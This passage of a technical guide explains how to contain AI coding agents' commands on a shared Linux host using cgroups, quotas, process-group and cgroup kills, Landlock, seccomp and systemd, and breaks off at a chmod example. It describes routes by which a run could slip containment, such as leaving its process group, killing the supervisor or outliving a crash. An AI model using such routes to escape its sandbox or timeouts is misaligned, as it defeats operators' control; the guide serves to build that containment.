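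Overcommitting memory by the same ratio would allow 24 runs with limits totalling 96 GiB. If they all used their full allowance, they would need 32 GiB more than the host has. A CPU shortage only delays processes, but a process can't continue without its memory. Once the kernel has dropped cached files, it can only swap memory to disk or kill processes. A host-wide OOM kill can terminate the supervisor or somebody else's run, even one well below its own limit.

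Reserving memory for the worst case wastes much of it. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded 144 coding tasks that agents carried out without resource limits, using two different models. Peak memory ranged from 197 MB to about 4 GB. The most extreme task peaked at 4,060 MB but used only 264 MB on average. Bursts of memory use typically lasted one or two seconds. They calculate that setting the limit at the peak wastes over 90% of the allocated memory. Average CPU use was low, at 13.2% of one core with one model and 7.6% with the other, partly because an agent spends much of its time waiting for the model. On their machine, with 24 cores and 128 GB of memory, memory would run out at 32 to 64 agents, while the CPUs would be at most 36% busy.

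These figures come from one agent program and one set of tasks, so operators should measure their own workload before relying on them. They suggest that twelve runs will rarely compete for CPUs and that many more than twelve would usually fit in memory. An operator who wants to admit more should set `memory.max` on `agents` to, say, 48 GiB. If too many bursts coincide, the kernel then kills processes inside `agents` and the supervisor keeps running. Some runs will still fail because of other runs' memory use. On a host that runs other people's jobs, that would be hard to justify without telling them, so the example admits twelve.

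### Keeping the supervisor and the model loop outside

The model loop is the part of the runtime that sends the conversation to the model and acts on its replies. If the loop shared run 17's cgroup, a test that used too much memory could get the loop killed along with the test suite, and the conversation would be lost.

Zheng and colleagues ran the agent program in the same container as its commands. They point out that an OOM kill there destroys minutes of accumulated context, which a restart may not reproduce. When they ran one task three times, it took 402, 222 and 259 seconds, and the agent produced three different solutions. They conclude that a resource manager should slow or freeze agents instead of killing them, which makes sense for their setup. In the example, however, an OOM kill ends only the commands, so the model can read that the test suite ran out of memory and try running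 fewer tests at once.

Keeping the supervisor outside the run's cgroup has other benefits. Inside, it would be paused whenever the run used up its CPU quota, which is when it might need to end a runaway command. It couldn't start a helper process once the run reached its limit of 256 processes. It would also kill itself when it wrote to `cgroup.kill`, because that ends every process in the cgroup.

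Zheng and colleagues' system, also called AgentCgroup, separates the two by giving each tool call a temporary cgroup below the agent's. A wrapper around bash creates this cgroup, and small programs in the kernel slow down low-priority calls when memory runs short. In a preliminary test, they replayed three recorded runs on a machine with too little memory for all of them. The kernel killed one run without isolation, while all three finished with AgentCgroup. The test doesn't show how much ordinary cgroup limits would have helped.

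A cgroup for each call would also suit run 17, because an OOM kill could then spare the database started by an earlier call. However, this isn't always possible. *TideSand* (2026), which describes a system for sharing machines among agent sandboxes, includes a port of AgentCgroup for comparison. The port couldn't create a cgroup for each call because of how its containers start commands, so it adjusted the limits of the whole sandbox instead. The supervisor in the example can do either, since it starts every command itself.

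### Per-process limits and sampling

Linux also has an older set of limits, called rlimits, which the shell command `ulimit` can set. Child processes inherit them through fork and keep them through exec, and an unprivileged process can lower its hard limits but cannot raise them again. Most rlimits apply to each process separately (Linux man-pages, *getrlimit(2)*), so a 4 GiB memory limit would let run 17's 256 processes use 1 TiB in total.

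| Rlimit | What it limits | Use for run 17 |
|---|---|---|
| `RLIMIT_AS` | One process's address space | None |
| `RLIMIT_CPU` | One process's CPU time | Optional |
| `RLIMIT_NPROC` | All processes and threads with the same real UID | A second limit behind `pids.max` |
| `RLIMIT_FSIZE` | The size of any one file | Stops a runaway log file |
| `RLIMIT_NOFILE` | One process's open descriptors | Worth setting |
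| `RLIMIT_CORE` | The size of a crash dump | Set to 0 |
| `RLIMIT_RSS` | Nothing on current kernels | None |

`RLIMIT_AS` is also a poor way to limit memory use, because some programs reserve far more address space than they use. The AddressSanitizer debugging tool, for example, reserves terabytes and fails under any sensible limit. `RLIMIT_NPROC` does apply across all of run 17's processes, but only because the run has its own UID.

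A runtime can also measure a command's usage itself and kill the command when it exceeds a limit. pkg.go.dev's *sandbox* (2026), the documentation for a Go package that runs agents' commands, describes a watcher that calls `ps` repeatedly, adds up the memory and CPU time of a process group, and kills the group if it exceeds a cap. This approach makes sense because the package also runs on macOS, which has no cgroups and rejects `RLIMIT_AS`, and because Go programs ignore the warning signal from `RLIMIT_CPU`. If the watcher can no longer take measurements, it kills the group rather than let it run without a cap.

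Sampling can still miss a short peak. Zheng and colleagues saw memory use change by up to 2.9 GB within one second. If a watcher checked run 17 once a second, the run could be at 3 GB at one check and near 6 GB before the next, well past its ceiling. If the peak ended before the next check, the watcher would miss it. With a cgroup, the kernel checks the limit as the run allocates memory. A process can also drop out of the watcher's total by leaving its process group, but run 17's processes can't leave their cgroup. On Linux, sampling is useful for progress reports and early warnings, but not for enforcing the limit.

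Runtimes must also limit how much output they keep in memory. If a test prints without end and the supervisor keeps all the output, it uses the supervisor's memory, which doesn't count towards run 17's limit. The Go package keeps output only up to a maximum and silently drops the rest. A supervisor should also cap the output, but tell the model when it has cut the output short.

### Disk space, file counts and bandwidth

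No cgroup controller limits how much disk space a run fills. `RLIMIT_FSIZE` doesn't either, because it only limits the size of each file, and a run can create many files. The Go package rejects any request for a disk limit because it can't enforce one, which is better than accepting the request and ignoring it.

Filesystems such as ext4 and XFS can enforce quotas by UID. The operator enables them on the filesystem that holds the workspaces, and the supervisor sets a quota before each run:

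```sh
setquota -u 30017 8388608 8388608 200000 200000 /srv
```

The first pair of numbers, in units of 1 KiB, limits space to 8 GiB. The second pair allows 200,000 files and directories. Each pair consists of a soft limit, which a user may exceed for a grace period, and a hard limit. Setting both to the same value removes the grace period. At the limit, writes fail with EDQUOT ("Disk quota exceeded") and other runs continue.

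The limit on files matters because ext4 has a fixed number of inodes. A run that creates millions of empty files can stop everyone else from creating files, even when the disk is nearly empty.

A quota covers one filesystem, so the operator needs one on each filesystem the run can write to, including those for `/tmp` and `/var/tmp` if they are separate. The quota counts every file the run's UID owns, no matter which run created it. If the supervisor archives an old workspace on the same filesystem without changing the owner, the archive counts against the quota of the next run with UID 30017. The supervisor should put archives on another filesystem or change their owner.

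Some filesystems also support project quotas, which apply to a directory tree by marking each file in it with a project number. A file's owner can normally change that number, so these quotas suit trusted software better than an agent's commands.

Disk bandwidth has no limit unless the operator sets one through `io.max`:

```sh
echo "8:0 rbps=209715200 wbps=104857600" > agents/run17/io.max
```

This allows reads of up to 200 MiB and writes of up to 100 MiB per second on device 8:0, and the kernel delays anything beyond that. At the maximum write rate, the run would need about 82 seconds to fill its quota. Programs usually write to memory first, and the kernel copies the data to disk later. It can attribute these later writes to the right cgroup only on ext2, ext4, btrfs, f2fs and XFS. On other filesystems they count towards the root cgroup, so run 17's limit wouldn't apply to them.

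### Costs the kernel doesn't count

`cpu.max` doesn't limit how long a program keeps a graphics processor (GPU) busy. A newer controller, `dmem`, can cap GPU memory if the driver supports it, and Heo's example uses Intel's `xe` driver. Run 17 doesn't need a GPU, so its Landlock rules should leave out the GPU's device files. Giving a whole GPU to each run that needs one is simplest.

The runtime calls the model from outside the run's cgroup, so cgroup limits don't cap what those calls cost. An agent can spend a lot on them while its commands use little CPU time. Zheng and colleagues found that agents ran the same test command at least three times in a row in 85% of tasks with one model and 97% with the other. One agent repeated a command 56 times. The supervisor should limit both the number of tool calls and the spending in each run.

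A run with network access can also overload somebody else's service, since sending thousands of small requests takes little CPU time or memory. The proxy is the right place to limit the number of requests per run. All runs reach the proxy from the same machine, so each needs its own proxy credential to distinguish it from the others.

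## Ending a run: timeouts, process groups and cgroup kills

If a test in run 17 waits forever for a reply, only the run's ten-minute timeout ends it. Timeouts can be hard to enforce because a command usually consists of several processes, and the runtime directly starts only the first.

### A timeout that leaves the work running

This Python code gives a command one second to finish:

```python
proc = subprocess.Popen("sleep 30; echo done", shell=True,
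                        stdout=subprocess.PIPE)
try:
    out, _ = proc.communicate(timeout=1)
except subprocess.TimeoutExpired:
    proc.kill()
    out, _ = proc.communicate()
```

It takes 30 seconds. With `shell=True`, `proc` refers to the shell, which starts `sleep` as a child process. `proc.kill()` kills the shell but not `sleep`, which has inherited the pipe that carries the command's output. `communicate()` reads from that pipe until end-of-file, which the kernel reports only after every process has closed the pipe's write end. If the surviving process were a test server that never exits, the runtime would hang forever.

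The code follows Python's *subprocess* documentation (Åstrand), which recommends killing the child after a timeout and then finishing the communication. Sun (2021), in *proc communicate not exiting on python subprocess timeout using PIPES*, asked for a correction because `communicate()` may block indefinitely even after the process has ended. A later addition, CPython's *Document not calling Popen.wait after Popen.communicate times out*, tells programmers to call `communicate()` again instead of `wait()`. This handles the pipes correctly, but it still blocks if another process holds one open.

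Python's simpler `subprocess.run` function used to hang in the same way. haizaar (2019), in *subprocess.run timeout does not function if shell=True and capture_output=True*, reported that a ten-second `sleep` with a timeout of 0.1 seconds returned after ten seconds. Smith's *Avoid a hang in subprocess.run timeout output capture* (2019) fixed the hang within three months. On Linux, `run` now waits only for the process it started and returns the output collected so far, but it still doesn't kill that process's children. For an agent runtime this is arguably worse than the hang, because the model gets a timeout message and continues while the old test suite is still changing files in the workspace.

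The correction is to start the command in a new session and kill its whole process group:

```python
proc = subprocess.Popen("sleep 30; echo done", shell=True,
                        stdout=subprocess.PIPE, start_new_session=True)
try:
    out, _ = proc.communicate(timeout=1)
except subprocess.TimeoutExpired:
    os.killpg(proc.pid, signal.SIGKILL)
    out, _ = proc.communicate(timeout=5)
```

The second `communicate()` also has a time limit, in case a process outside the group still holds the pipe open. If that limit expires too, the runtime should close its end of the pipe and return the output it has collected.

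An open pipe can also delay the result of a command that has finished. Agents often start a development server with a command such as `python -m http.server &`. The shell exits at once, but the server keeps the pipe open, so `communicate()` waits for the full ten minutes. A runtime that allows background processes should watch for the shell's exit separately, read any output left in the pipe and return the result.

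### Process groups and sessions

A process group is a set of processes that can receive one signal together. Its ID is the process ID of the group leader, the process that created it. According to *setpgid(2)* in the Linux man-pages, a child inherits its parent's group through fork and keeps it through exec, so everything the test suite starts is in the same group unless a program changes that. `killpg` is a wrapper that calls `kill` with the group's ID as a negative number. The kernel then signals every process in that group, according to Arch Linux's copy of the manual.

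A session is a set of process groups and may have a controlling terminal. The `setsid` system call creates a new session and a new process group, and makes the caller the leader of both (Linux Programmer's Manual, *SETSID(2)*). Python's `start_new_session=True` calls `setsid` in the child before exec.

A new group inside the runtime's own session would be enough for `killpg`, and Python can create one with `process_group=0`. A new session is better when the runtime runs in a terminal, as on a developer's laptop. If a command in a background group tries to read from the terminal, for example to ask for a password, the kernel suspends it, and it stays suspended until its timeout. A new session starts without a terminal, so opening the terminal fails immediately. The launcher should also connect standard input to `/dev/null`.

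Pressing Ctrl-C sends a signal only to the terminal's foreground process group, which doesn't include the run. The supervisor has to catch that signal and end the run.

The supervisor mustn't signal a process group before it exists, and the child must join the group before exec. Shells face the same race when they create a group for each job. The *setpgid(3p)* page of the POSIX Programmer's Manual describes their solution, in which both parent and child call `setpgid` for the child and either call can succeed first. If the child has already executed its program, the parent's call fails with EACCES, which the parent can ignore because the child changed its group before exec.

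This method doesn't work with `setsid` because a group leader can't call it, and the supervisor's `setpgid` call would make the child a group leader if it came first. Linux man-pages' *setsid(2)* explains that this rule keeps a leader from ending up in a different session from the rest of its group. The launcher should therefore call `setsid` alone, while the supervisor waits.

The supervisor can use a pipe that closes on exec to detect when the child is ready. If a step fails, the launcher writes an error code to the pipe. If every step succeeds, exec closes the pipe and the supervisor reads end-of-file. `Popen` works this way, so the new group exists by the time `Popen` returns. The supervisor should start its clock before the fork because the launcher can block, for example while loading a program from an unresponsive network filesystem.

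### Keeping the group's number reserved

When a process exits, the kernel keeps its ID and exit status until its parent collects the status with a call such as `waitpid`. Until then the process is a zombie, and collecting its status is called reaping.

The supervisor shouldn't reap the group leader until it has signalled the group. Suppose the shell leading the group exits just before the timeout, with no other process left in the group, and one thread of the supervisor reaps it. The kernel can now give the shell's PID to a new process, perhaps the first process of run 18. If the timeout thread then calls `killpg`, it kills run 18's tests, which it has permission to do because the supervisor runs as root. This takes unlucky timing, but a host that starts thousands of processes a minute reuses PIDs sooner.

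The kernel won't reuse a process group's ID while the group's leader is unreaped. To detect that a child has exited without reaping it, the supervisor can call `waitid` with the `WNOWAIT` flag. Python's `Popen.poll()` and `Popen.wait()` both reap. The corrected example is safe because `communicate()` doesn't reap the shell while the pipe is still open.

### The shutdown sequence for run 17

The test suite is run 17's last command, so its ten-minute timeout also ends the run:

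```python
def end_run(leader, cgroup, uid):
    os.killpg(leader, signal.SIGTERM)             # at 600 s
    os.killpg(leader, signal.SIGCONT)
    wait_until_empty(cgroup, seconds=5)
    os.killpg(leader, signal.SIGKILL)             # at 605 s
    (cgroup / "cgroup.kill").write_text("1")
    if not wait_until_empty(cgroup, seconds=10):
        return quarantine(uid)
    os.waitpid(leader, 0)
    cgroup.rmdir()
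    if processes_of(uid):
        quarantine(uid)
```

SIGTERM lets programs save their work and delete temporary files. SIGCONT follows because a stopped process doesn't act on SIGTERM until it resumes. The five-second wait is usually long enough for a small test database to shut down cleanly, and it gives a hostile program only five more seconds to run.

Python has a default handler for SIGINT, the signal Ctrl-C sends, but none for SIGTERM, so SIGTERM normally kills pytest before it prints a summary of the tests it has finished. To get partial results, a runtime can send SIGINT a few seconds before SIGTERM.

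At 605 seconds the supervisor sends SIGKILL to the process group and then writes `1` to `cgroup.kill`. According to Heo, this write sends SIGKILL to every process in the cgroup and all cgroups below it, including processes that are forking or being moved to another cgroup at that moment. This makes the SIGKILL to the process group almost redundant. The group kill matters more when a command times out mid-run, because the supervisor can end that command's group without killing the run's database.

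`cgroup.kill` needs Linux 5.14. On older kernels, the agent framework described in Synwire's *Process Sandboxing* kills the cgroup's processes one at a time. A supervisor that does this has to keep rereading the process list and killing what it finds, since a process can fork after the list is read. Writing `1` to `cgroup.freeze` first helps because it stops every process in the cgroup, and SIGKILL still ends frozen processes.

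The supervisor then waits until the `populated` field in `cgroup.events` changes to 0. The kernel sends a notification when this happens, so the supervisor doesn't need to poll the file. Zombies don't count as live processes, so the field can reach 0 before the supervisor has reaped the leader.

The last step looks for processes that still have UID 30017:

```sh
ps -o pid=,stat=,cgroup=,args= -U 30017 -u 30017
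```

The two options match the real and the effective UID. The supervisor should ignore zombies, since they can't run and their new parent will soon reap them. Anything else on the list is a live process outside the run's cgroup. The supervisor should log the process and its cgroup before killing it, because the cgroup usually shows which service started it.

To kill every process running as UID 30017 at once, the supervisor can start a helper, switch it to that UID and have it call `kill(-1, SIGKILL)`. The helper needs the same checks as the launcher, because if its change of user failed and it continued as root, the call would kill nearly every process on the host.

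The supervisor should kill the cgroup and run the checks however the run ends, since even a successful test suite can leave processes behind. UT Austin's example puts the cgroup kill in a `finally` block, which runs after a normal exit, a timeout or an error in the supervisor.

All of this requires root or the CAP_KILL capability, because the supervisor and the run have different UIDs. According to a comment on Python's bug tracker, a parent that isn't allowed to signal its child shouldn't wait for it, since the parent can't force the child to exit.

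Python reports a process that died from signal 9 as `-9`, whether the supervisor or the kernel's OOM killer sent the signal. To tell the model which one killed the process, the supervisor has to record its own kills and compare them with the cgroup's count of OOM kills.

### What can survive each step

| Step | What it ends | What can survive |
|---|---|---|
| SIGTERM to the group | Programs that exit when asked | Programs that ignore the signal |
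| SIGKILL to the group | Everything still in the group | Programs that moved to another group or session |
| `cgroup.kill` | Everything in the run's cgroup and below it | Work that another service started |
| Search by UID | Other processes with UID 30017 | Work that a service runs under another UID |

A program can have legitimate reasons to leave its process group. A daemon (a long-running background program) traditionally forks, lets the parent exit and calls `setsid` in the child, so that closing a terminal doesn't end it. PostgreSQL's `pg_ctl` starts the database in its own session. If run 17's tests start a database this way, `killpg` misses it, but the database stays in the run's cgroup.

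When job control is on, Bash puts each job in its own process group. If a runtime keeps one interactive shell open, killing the shell's group may therefore leave the current command running. Linux has no system call that signals every process in a session.

Some runtimes look for leftover processes by following parent IDs down from the shell. This misses orphans, which are processes whose parent has died, because the kernel gives them a new parent. The new parent is normally process 1, but according to Debian's copy of the manual, a process that has marked itself as a "child subreaper" adopts the orphans among its descendants. Getting a new parent doesn't change an orphan's process group, session, cgroup or UID, so those are better ways to find it.

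If the runtime is process 1, as it often is in a container, it has to reap every orphan that exits. Otherwise zombies pile up and count towards the cgroups' process limits.

None of these steps reliably ends work that the run requested from another service, such as a container started by the Docker daemon. The supervisor can prevent such work only by denying the run access to those services beforehand.

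A process in uninterruptible sleep is waiting inside the kernel, usually for a disk or a network filesystem, and `ps` shows its state as `D`. The kernel accepts SIGKILL for it, but the process dies only when the operation returns. If a file server has stopped responding, the process may remain for hours, or until someone restarts the host.

The supervisor therefore needs a time limit on its own wait. In the code above, it stops waiting after ten seconds and quarantines UID 30017. It shouldn't delete the workspace, reuse the UID or count the run's 4 GiB as free until the process is gone. If several runs are stuck at once, the cause is usually a storage fault, and the host should stop accepting work.

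### Killing a PID namespace instead

A PID namespace gives a group of processes its own numbering, starting at 1. When process 1 ends, the kernel sends SIGKILL to all the others, according to *pid_namespaces(7)* in the Linux man-pages. A daemon can't avoid this by starting a new session, because its children always stay in the namespace or in one nested inside it.

A PID namespace also hides the host's other processes from the run, provided the run has its own `/proc`. PID namespaces work on kernels too old for `cgroup.kill`. The main inconvenience is that process 1 has to reap orphans and ignores SIGTERM unless it has installed a handler. Pytest is poorly suited to being process 1 for both reasons, so container tools often add a small init program.

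A namespace for each tool call would also kill any database that an earlier call started. To keep the database running, the supervisor needs one init process that lasts as long as the run, and every later command has to join its namespace.

The example already gives each run its own cgroup to limit memory, and one write to `cgroup.kill` kills every process in it. A PID namespace is worth adding if the operator wants to hide other processes from the run, or if the runtime can't manage cgroups. Like a cgroup kill, killing the namespace misses processes that other services started on the run's behalf, and it can't end a process in uninterruptible sleep until that sleep ends.

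### Which time to limit

A timeout on each command still lets a run continue indefinitely, because the model can keep issuing new commands. Zheng and colleagues saw an agent repeat a command 56 times. With a ten-minute limit per call, those repeats could have taken more than nine hours.

| Limit | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time per call | A command that hangs | Endless repetition |
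| Elapsed time per run | Repetition, and long waits between calls | A hang early in a long run |
| Idle time | A hang, well before the other limits | A program that prints in a loop |
| CPU time | Heavy computation, even on a busy host | A program that sleeps |

Each run's time limit should include time spent waiting for the model, because the run keeps its UID, workspace and background processes while it waits. If the model's provider has an outage, the supervisor may have to end the run even though nothing is wrong with the project.

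An idle limit ends a command that has shown no activity for a while. Output alone is a poor measure of activity, because Python buffers printed text when it writes to a pipe and one slow test can print nothing for minutes. It's safer to end a command only if it has printed nothing and used no more than a trace of CPU time. A test that waits for a slow service still looks idle, so the limit should be generous.

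To measure a call's CPU time, the supervisor can read `usage_usec` from the cgroup's `cpu.stat` file when the call starts and subtract that value from later readings. The figure covers every process in the cgroup and its descendants, so a run can't evade the limit by forking, as it could with the per-process `RLIMIT_CPU`. Sampling works well for CPU time, unlike memory, because the total never falls. With one check a second, run 17 can exceed its limit by about two seconds of CPU time.

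A limit on CPU time is fairer than one on elapsed time when the host is crowded. The test suite takes eight minutes, or twelve when all twelve runs are busy, but uses 16 minutes of CPU time either way. It could finish under limits of 18 minutes of CPU time and 20 minutes of elapsed time.

Some runtimes pause a run while a person decides whether to approve a request. The supervisor can freeze the cgroup during the pause and subtract the pause from the run's elapsed time. On kernels that provide it, `cgroup.stat.local` reports how long the cgroup has been frozen.

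The supervisor should measure elapsed time with the monotonic clock, which doesn't jump when someone corrects the system time. It can't rely on wrapping the command in `timeout` instead, because `timeout` would run under UID 30017 and the run's processes could kill it.

### If the supervisor dies

If the supervisor crashes, the kernel doesn't end its children. Run 17's processes get a new parent and keep running with the same UID, Landlock domain and cgroup limits, but without a timeout. A program may fail when it next writes to the broken pipe, but if it prints nothing it can run for days.

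systemd can clean up. By default, when a service's main process dies, systemd kills everything left in the service's cgroup. This includes the runs if the supervisor created their cgroups in its delegated subtree. If each run is a systemd service of its own, it survives the supervisor's death, but systemd can enforce the deadline. `RuntimeMaxSec=600` and `TimeoutStopSec=5` produce the same SIGTERM and SIGKILL times as the sequence above. A supervisor can also hang without dying, and `WatchdogSec=` makes systemd end it if it stops reporting that it is alive.

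Without systemd, the launcher can ask for a parent-death signal:

```c
if (prctl(PR_SET_PDEATHSIG, SIGKILL) != 0) _exit(126);
if (getppid() != supervisor_pid)           _exit(126);
```

The second line handles a supervisor that died before the first line took effect. The launcher must make this request after switching to UID 30017, because changing user clears it. The kernel sends the signal when the thread that created the child exits, so a runtime that starts commands from short-lived threads would kill them by accident. The command's children don't inherit the setting, and the command can turn it off. It is useful for accidents on a laptop but can't be the only protection on a server.

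Whatever the host uses, the supervisor should clean up when it starts, before it accepts new runs:

```sh
echo 1 > /sys/fs/cgroup/agents/cgroup.kill
```

This ends every run from before the crash, since the write also applies to the cgroups below `agents`. The supervisor then waits for `agents` to become empty, checks all the UIDs it had assigned and reports the interrupted runs as failed. It shouldn't rely on process IDs saved before the crash, because other processes may have them by now. Trying to resume the runs is rarely worthwhile, because the supervisor has lost their output pipes and can no longer collect their exit statuses.

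### Landlock's signal scope

A run that can kill its supervisor can remove its own timeout. Separate UIDs prevent this on the example host, but on a laptop where the agent runs under the developer's account, any command it runs can signal the runtime.

Since ABI 6, Landlock can restrict signals as well:

```c
attr.scoped = LANDLOCK_SCOPE_SIGNAL
            | LANDLOCK_SCOPE_ABSTRACT_UNIX_SOCKET;
```

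A process with this restriction can signal only processes in its own Landlock domain or a nested one, and Salaün notes that no rule can add an exception. The supervisor is outside the domain, so it can still signal the run. In June 2026, kernel developers fixed a gap in this restriction involving process groups, according to Salaün's *Landlock update for v7.2-rc1* (2026).

The restriction is also useful with separate UIDs. When the supervisor starts a helper as UID 30017 to collect a report, Landlock stops the run's other processes from killing it because the helper is outside their domain.

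As with tracing, the signal restriction applies between tool calls that each enforce their own ruleset, so an agent can't stop a server it started in an earlier call. The `kill` command fails with "Operation not permitted", and the model may waste several calls trying to work out why. The single restricted parent process solves this too, provided the individual commands don't add the restriction again. Otherwise, the runtime can offer the model a separate tool for stopping background processes, with the supervisor checking that a process is in the run's cgroup before stopping it.

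## Putting the layers together in one launcher

Killing run 17's cgroup stops the test suite only if the launcher put the suite in that cgroup. The launcher does this between fork and exec, when it also applies most of the other layers. Some steps give up a privilege or block a system call that another step needs, so some of them must run in a fixed order.

### The launch sequence for run 17

The supervisor prepares as much as it can before the fork, because the child can safely call only a limited set of functions afterwards.

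```
SUPERVISOR (root)
   refuse the run unless Landlock, the firewall table and a free UID are available
   create the workspace, disk quota and network namespace for run 17
   create the cgroup agents/run17 and write its limits
   prepare the seccomp filter, arguments, environment and status pipe
   fork

LAUNCHER (the child; if a step fails, it reports the step and exits)
1. write 0 to agents/run17/cgroup.procs      # needs root
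   set oom_score_adj and the rlimits
   join the network namespace run17          # needs root
2. setsid()                                  # new session and process group
   unblock all signals and restore their default actions
3. connect stdin to /dev/null, stdout and stderr to the output pipes
   close every other descriptor except the status pipe
4. setgroups, setresgid, setresuid           # gives up root for UID 30017
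   confirm that setuid(0) fails
   chdir to /srv/runs/17/project
5. prctl(PR_SET_NO_NEW_PRIVS)
6. build the ruleset, then landlock_restrict_self
7. load the seccomp filter
8. execve /usr/bin/python3 -m pytest with the clean environment
```

The launcher resets signals because a program keeps its parent's blocked and ignored signals through exec. Otherwise, if the runtime ignored SIGTERM, pytest would ignore it too and keep running for the whole five-second grace period at the end of the run. The working directory also survives exec. The launcher sets it after changing user so that the kernel checks the run's own permissions.

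The table shows whether each pair of neighbouring steps has to happen in this order.

| Steps | Required order? | If the launcher reverses them |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the cgroup, start a session | No | Nothing breaks |
| Start a session, close inherited files | No | Nothing breaks |
| Close inherited files, drop the user | No, but safer | The runtime's files stay open for a moment in a process with the run's UID |
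| Drop the user, set no_new_privs | Only if a setuid program such as `sudo` changes the user | `sudo` gains no privileges, so the change fails |
| Set no_new_privs, enforce Landlock | Yes | `landlock_restrict_self` fails with EPERM |
| Enforce Landlock, load seccomp | Only if the filter refuses Landlock's system calls | The launcher can't enforce its ruleset |
| Load seccomp, start the command | Yes | Exec has replaced the launcher, so nothing loads the filter |

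Closing files before switching users helps when run 17 already has other processes, such as a database from an earlier tool call. Once the launcher switches to UID 30017, those processes may signal it. Until exec, its memory is also a copy of the supervisor's, including any API keys. The kernel normally prevents those processes from tracing the launcher, because a process that changes its user this way stops being dumpable, and Landlock also restricts what they can trace. Switching users first therefore doesn't open an obvious hole, but the launcher would then rely on those checks to protect its open files as well as its memory.

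Some non-adjacent steps also have a fixed order. Entering the cgroup and the network namespace requires root privileges, so both must come before the change of user. Until recently, a launcher could enforce Landlock as root and change user afterwards. With ABI 12, a ruleset can also restrict capabilities, and according to Salaün this covers every use of a capability after enforcement, however the process obtained it. If such a ruleset doesn't allow CAP_SETUID and CAP_SETGID, enforcing it first makes the change of user fail. The `setuid(0)` check should also come before Landlock, because the ruleset could otherwise make the call fail while the process still holds CAP_SETUID, and the launcher would miss an incomplete privilege drop.

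Entering the cgroup first also ensures that the kernel counts the memory for run 17's Landlock rulesets towards that run's cgroup. However, a run already at its memory limit, perhaps because of leftover files in `/dev/shm`, may then fail to start its next command. The supervisor can see from the status pipe which step failed, so it can report to the model that memory ran out.

A supervisor can instead create the child directly in the cgroup with `clone3`. It still needs privileges, because the usual restrictions on moving processes between cgroups apply, according to draft manual text in Kerrisk's *clone.2* (2020). Using `clone3` enforces the process limit more strictly, because the kernel checks `pids.max` when it creates a process but not when one moves in. A launcher that writes its own ID to the cgroup can therefore become run 17's 257th process, whereas a `clone3` call that would create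 that process fails.

systemd follows a similar order. Poettering (2016), in *execute*, moved seccomp to the last step before exec, so that the filter would interfere as little as possible with systemd's own code. The same change moved no_new_privs after the switch to an SELinux or AppArmor context, because the flag can block that switch. He expected the change to break some existing setups, whose policies would now have to permit the later steps. If the operator adds an AppArmor profile to run 17, the launcher should likewise request it just before setting no_new_privs.

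### The nearest systemd equivalent

systemd can start a transient unit, a temporary service without a configuration file on disk. This command comes close to the launcher above:

```sh
systemd-run --unit=run17-tests --slice=agents.slice \
  --service-type=exec --wait --pipe --collect \
  --setenv=HOME=/srv/runs/17 \
  -p User=30017 -p Group=30017 -p NoNewPrivileges=yes \
  -p WorkingDirectory=/srv/runs/17/project \
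  -p ProtectSystem=strict -p ReadWritePaths=/srv/runs/17 \
  -p ProtectHome=yes -p PrivateTmp=yes \
  -p NetworkNamespacePath=/run/netns/run17 \
  -p RestrictNamespaces=yes -p SystemCallArchitectures=native \
  -p RestrictAddressFamilies="AF_UNIX AF_INET AF_INET6" \
  -p SystemCallFilter="~@keyring bpf io_uring_setup perf_event_open userfaultfd" \
  -p SystemCallErrorNumber=EPERM \
  -p CPUQuota=200% -p MemoryMax=4G -p MemorySwapMax=0 \
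  -p OOMPolicy=kill -p TasksMax=256 \
  -p RuntimeMaxSec=600 -p TimeoutStopSec=5 \
  /usr/bin/python3 -m pytest
```

The test suite is then a child of systemd rather than of the runtime. It never holds a copy of the runtime's memory or environment, and the only file descriptors it gets from the runtime are the three that `--pipe` passes on.

The main missing layer is Landlock. `ProtectSystem=strict` makes the directory tree read-only apart from a few special filesystems, but the run can still read any world-readable file outside the home directories. An operator can hide more with `InaccessiblePaths=` by listing the paths to hide, whereas with Landlock they list only what to allow.

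In *Sandboxing services with Landlock*, Salaün (2025) proposed a `LandlockConfig=` setting that would point a service to a directory of rule files. systemd 261 came out in June 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The systemd 261 release brings a software TPM, new OS installer* (2026). Landlock does not appear in the service-manager changes for that version in systemd's *NEWS* (2026), or in the August draft notes for version 262.

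The proposed format also wouldn't suit untrusted commands, because adding a rule file can loosen the sandbox. If one file targets ABI 5 and another ABI 4, the combined result uses ABI 4 and allows everything that either file allows. Unlike these files, a layer added in the kernel can only tighten the sandbox.

For now, the unit can start a small program that enforces Landlock and then executes pytest. Salaün lists the standard command-line tool `setpriv` among those that support Landlock. systemd loads its seccomp filter before this small program starts, so the filter has to permit Landlock's system calls, as the one above does.

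The operator still has to set the disk quota, run the proxy and search by UID for leftover processes. The unit's settings cover only one command. If every tool call gets its own unit, the memory and process limits should be set on a slice, which is a cgroup that can hold several units. Otherwise, each call gets a separate 4 GiB memory limit.

### Which layer stops which hazard

The next table assumes a run that uses the filtering proxy, because run 17's empty network namespace leaves no permitted host to send data to. "Stops" means the layer prevents the hazard by itself, if it works and the operator has configured it as described. "Limits" means the layer blocks some routes or reduces the damage. The UID column includes file permissions and the disk quota, which counts files by UID. The Landlock column includes socket restrictions up to ABI 10.

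| Hazard | UID | Landlock | Firewall and proxy | seccomp | cgroup ceilings | Group kill | cgroup kill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading another run's files | Stops | Stops | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Reading a secret that is open to everyone | No effect | Stops | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Writing outside the workspace | Limits | Stops | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
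| Exhausting the host's memory | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Stops | Limits | Limits |
| Leaving a process behind | Limits | No effect | No effect | No effect | Limits | Limits | Stops |
| Filling the disk | Stops | Limits | No effect | No effect | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Sending data to a permitted host | Limits | Limits | Limits | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
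| Asking a local service to act for the run | Limits | Limits | Limits | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Exploiting a kernel flaw | Limits | Limits | No effect | Limits | No effect | No effect | No effect |

no_new_privs has no column because it mainly keeps the others intact.

Nothing in the table stops a run from sending data to a permitted host. File permissions and Landlock limit what the run can read, and the proxy can cap the number and size of requests. But the run has to read its own project, so if the source code must stay private, the run shouldn't have network access.

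Blocking requests to local services also takes several layers. File permissions protect Docker's socket, Landlock blocks UNIX sockets that are open to everyone, and the firewall covers services that listen on TCP ports. A service that accepts connections another way still needs its own check.

### Three gaps that another layer covers

**Changing permissions.** Landlock doesn't restrict `chmod`. Suppose a command in run 17 tries to open run 18's project to everyone:

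```sh
chmod -R 777 /srv/runs/18/project
```

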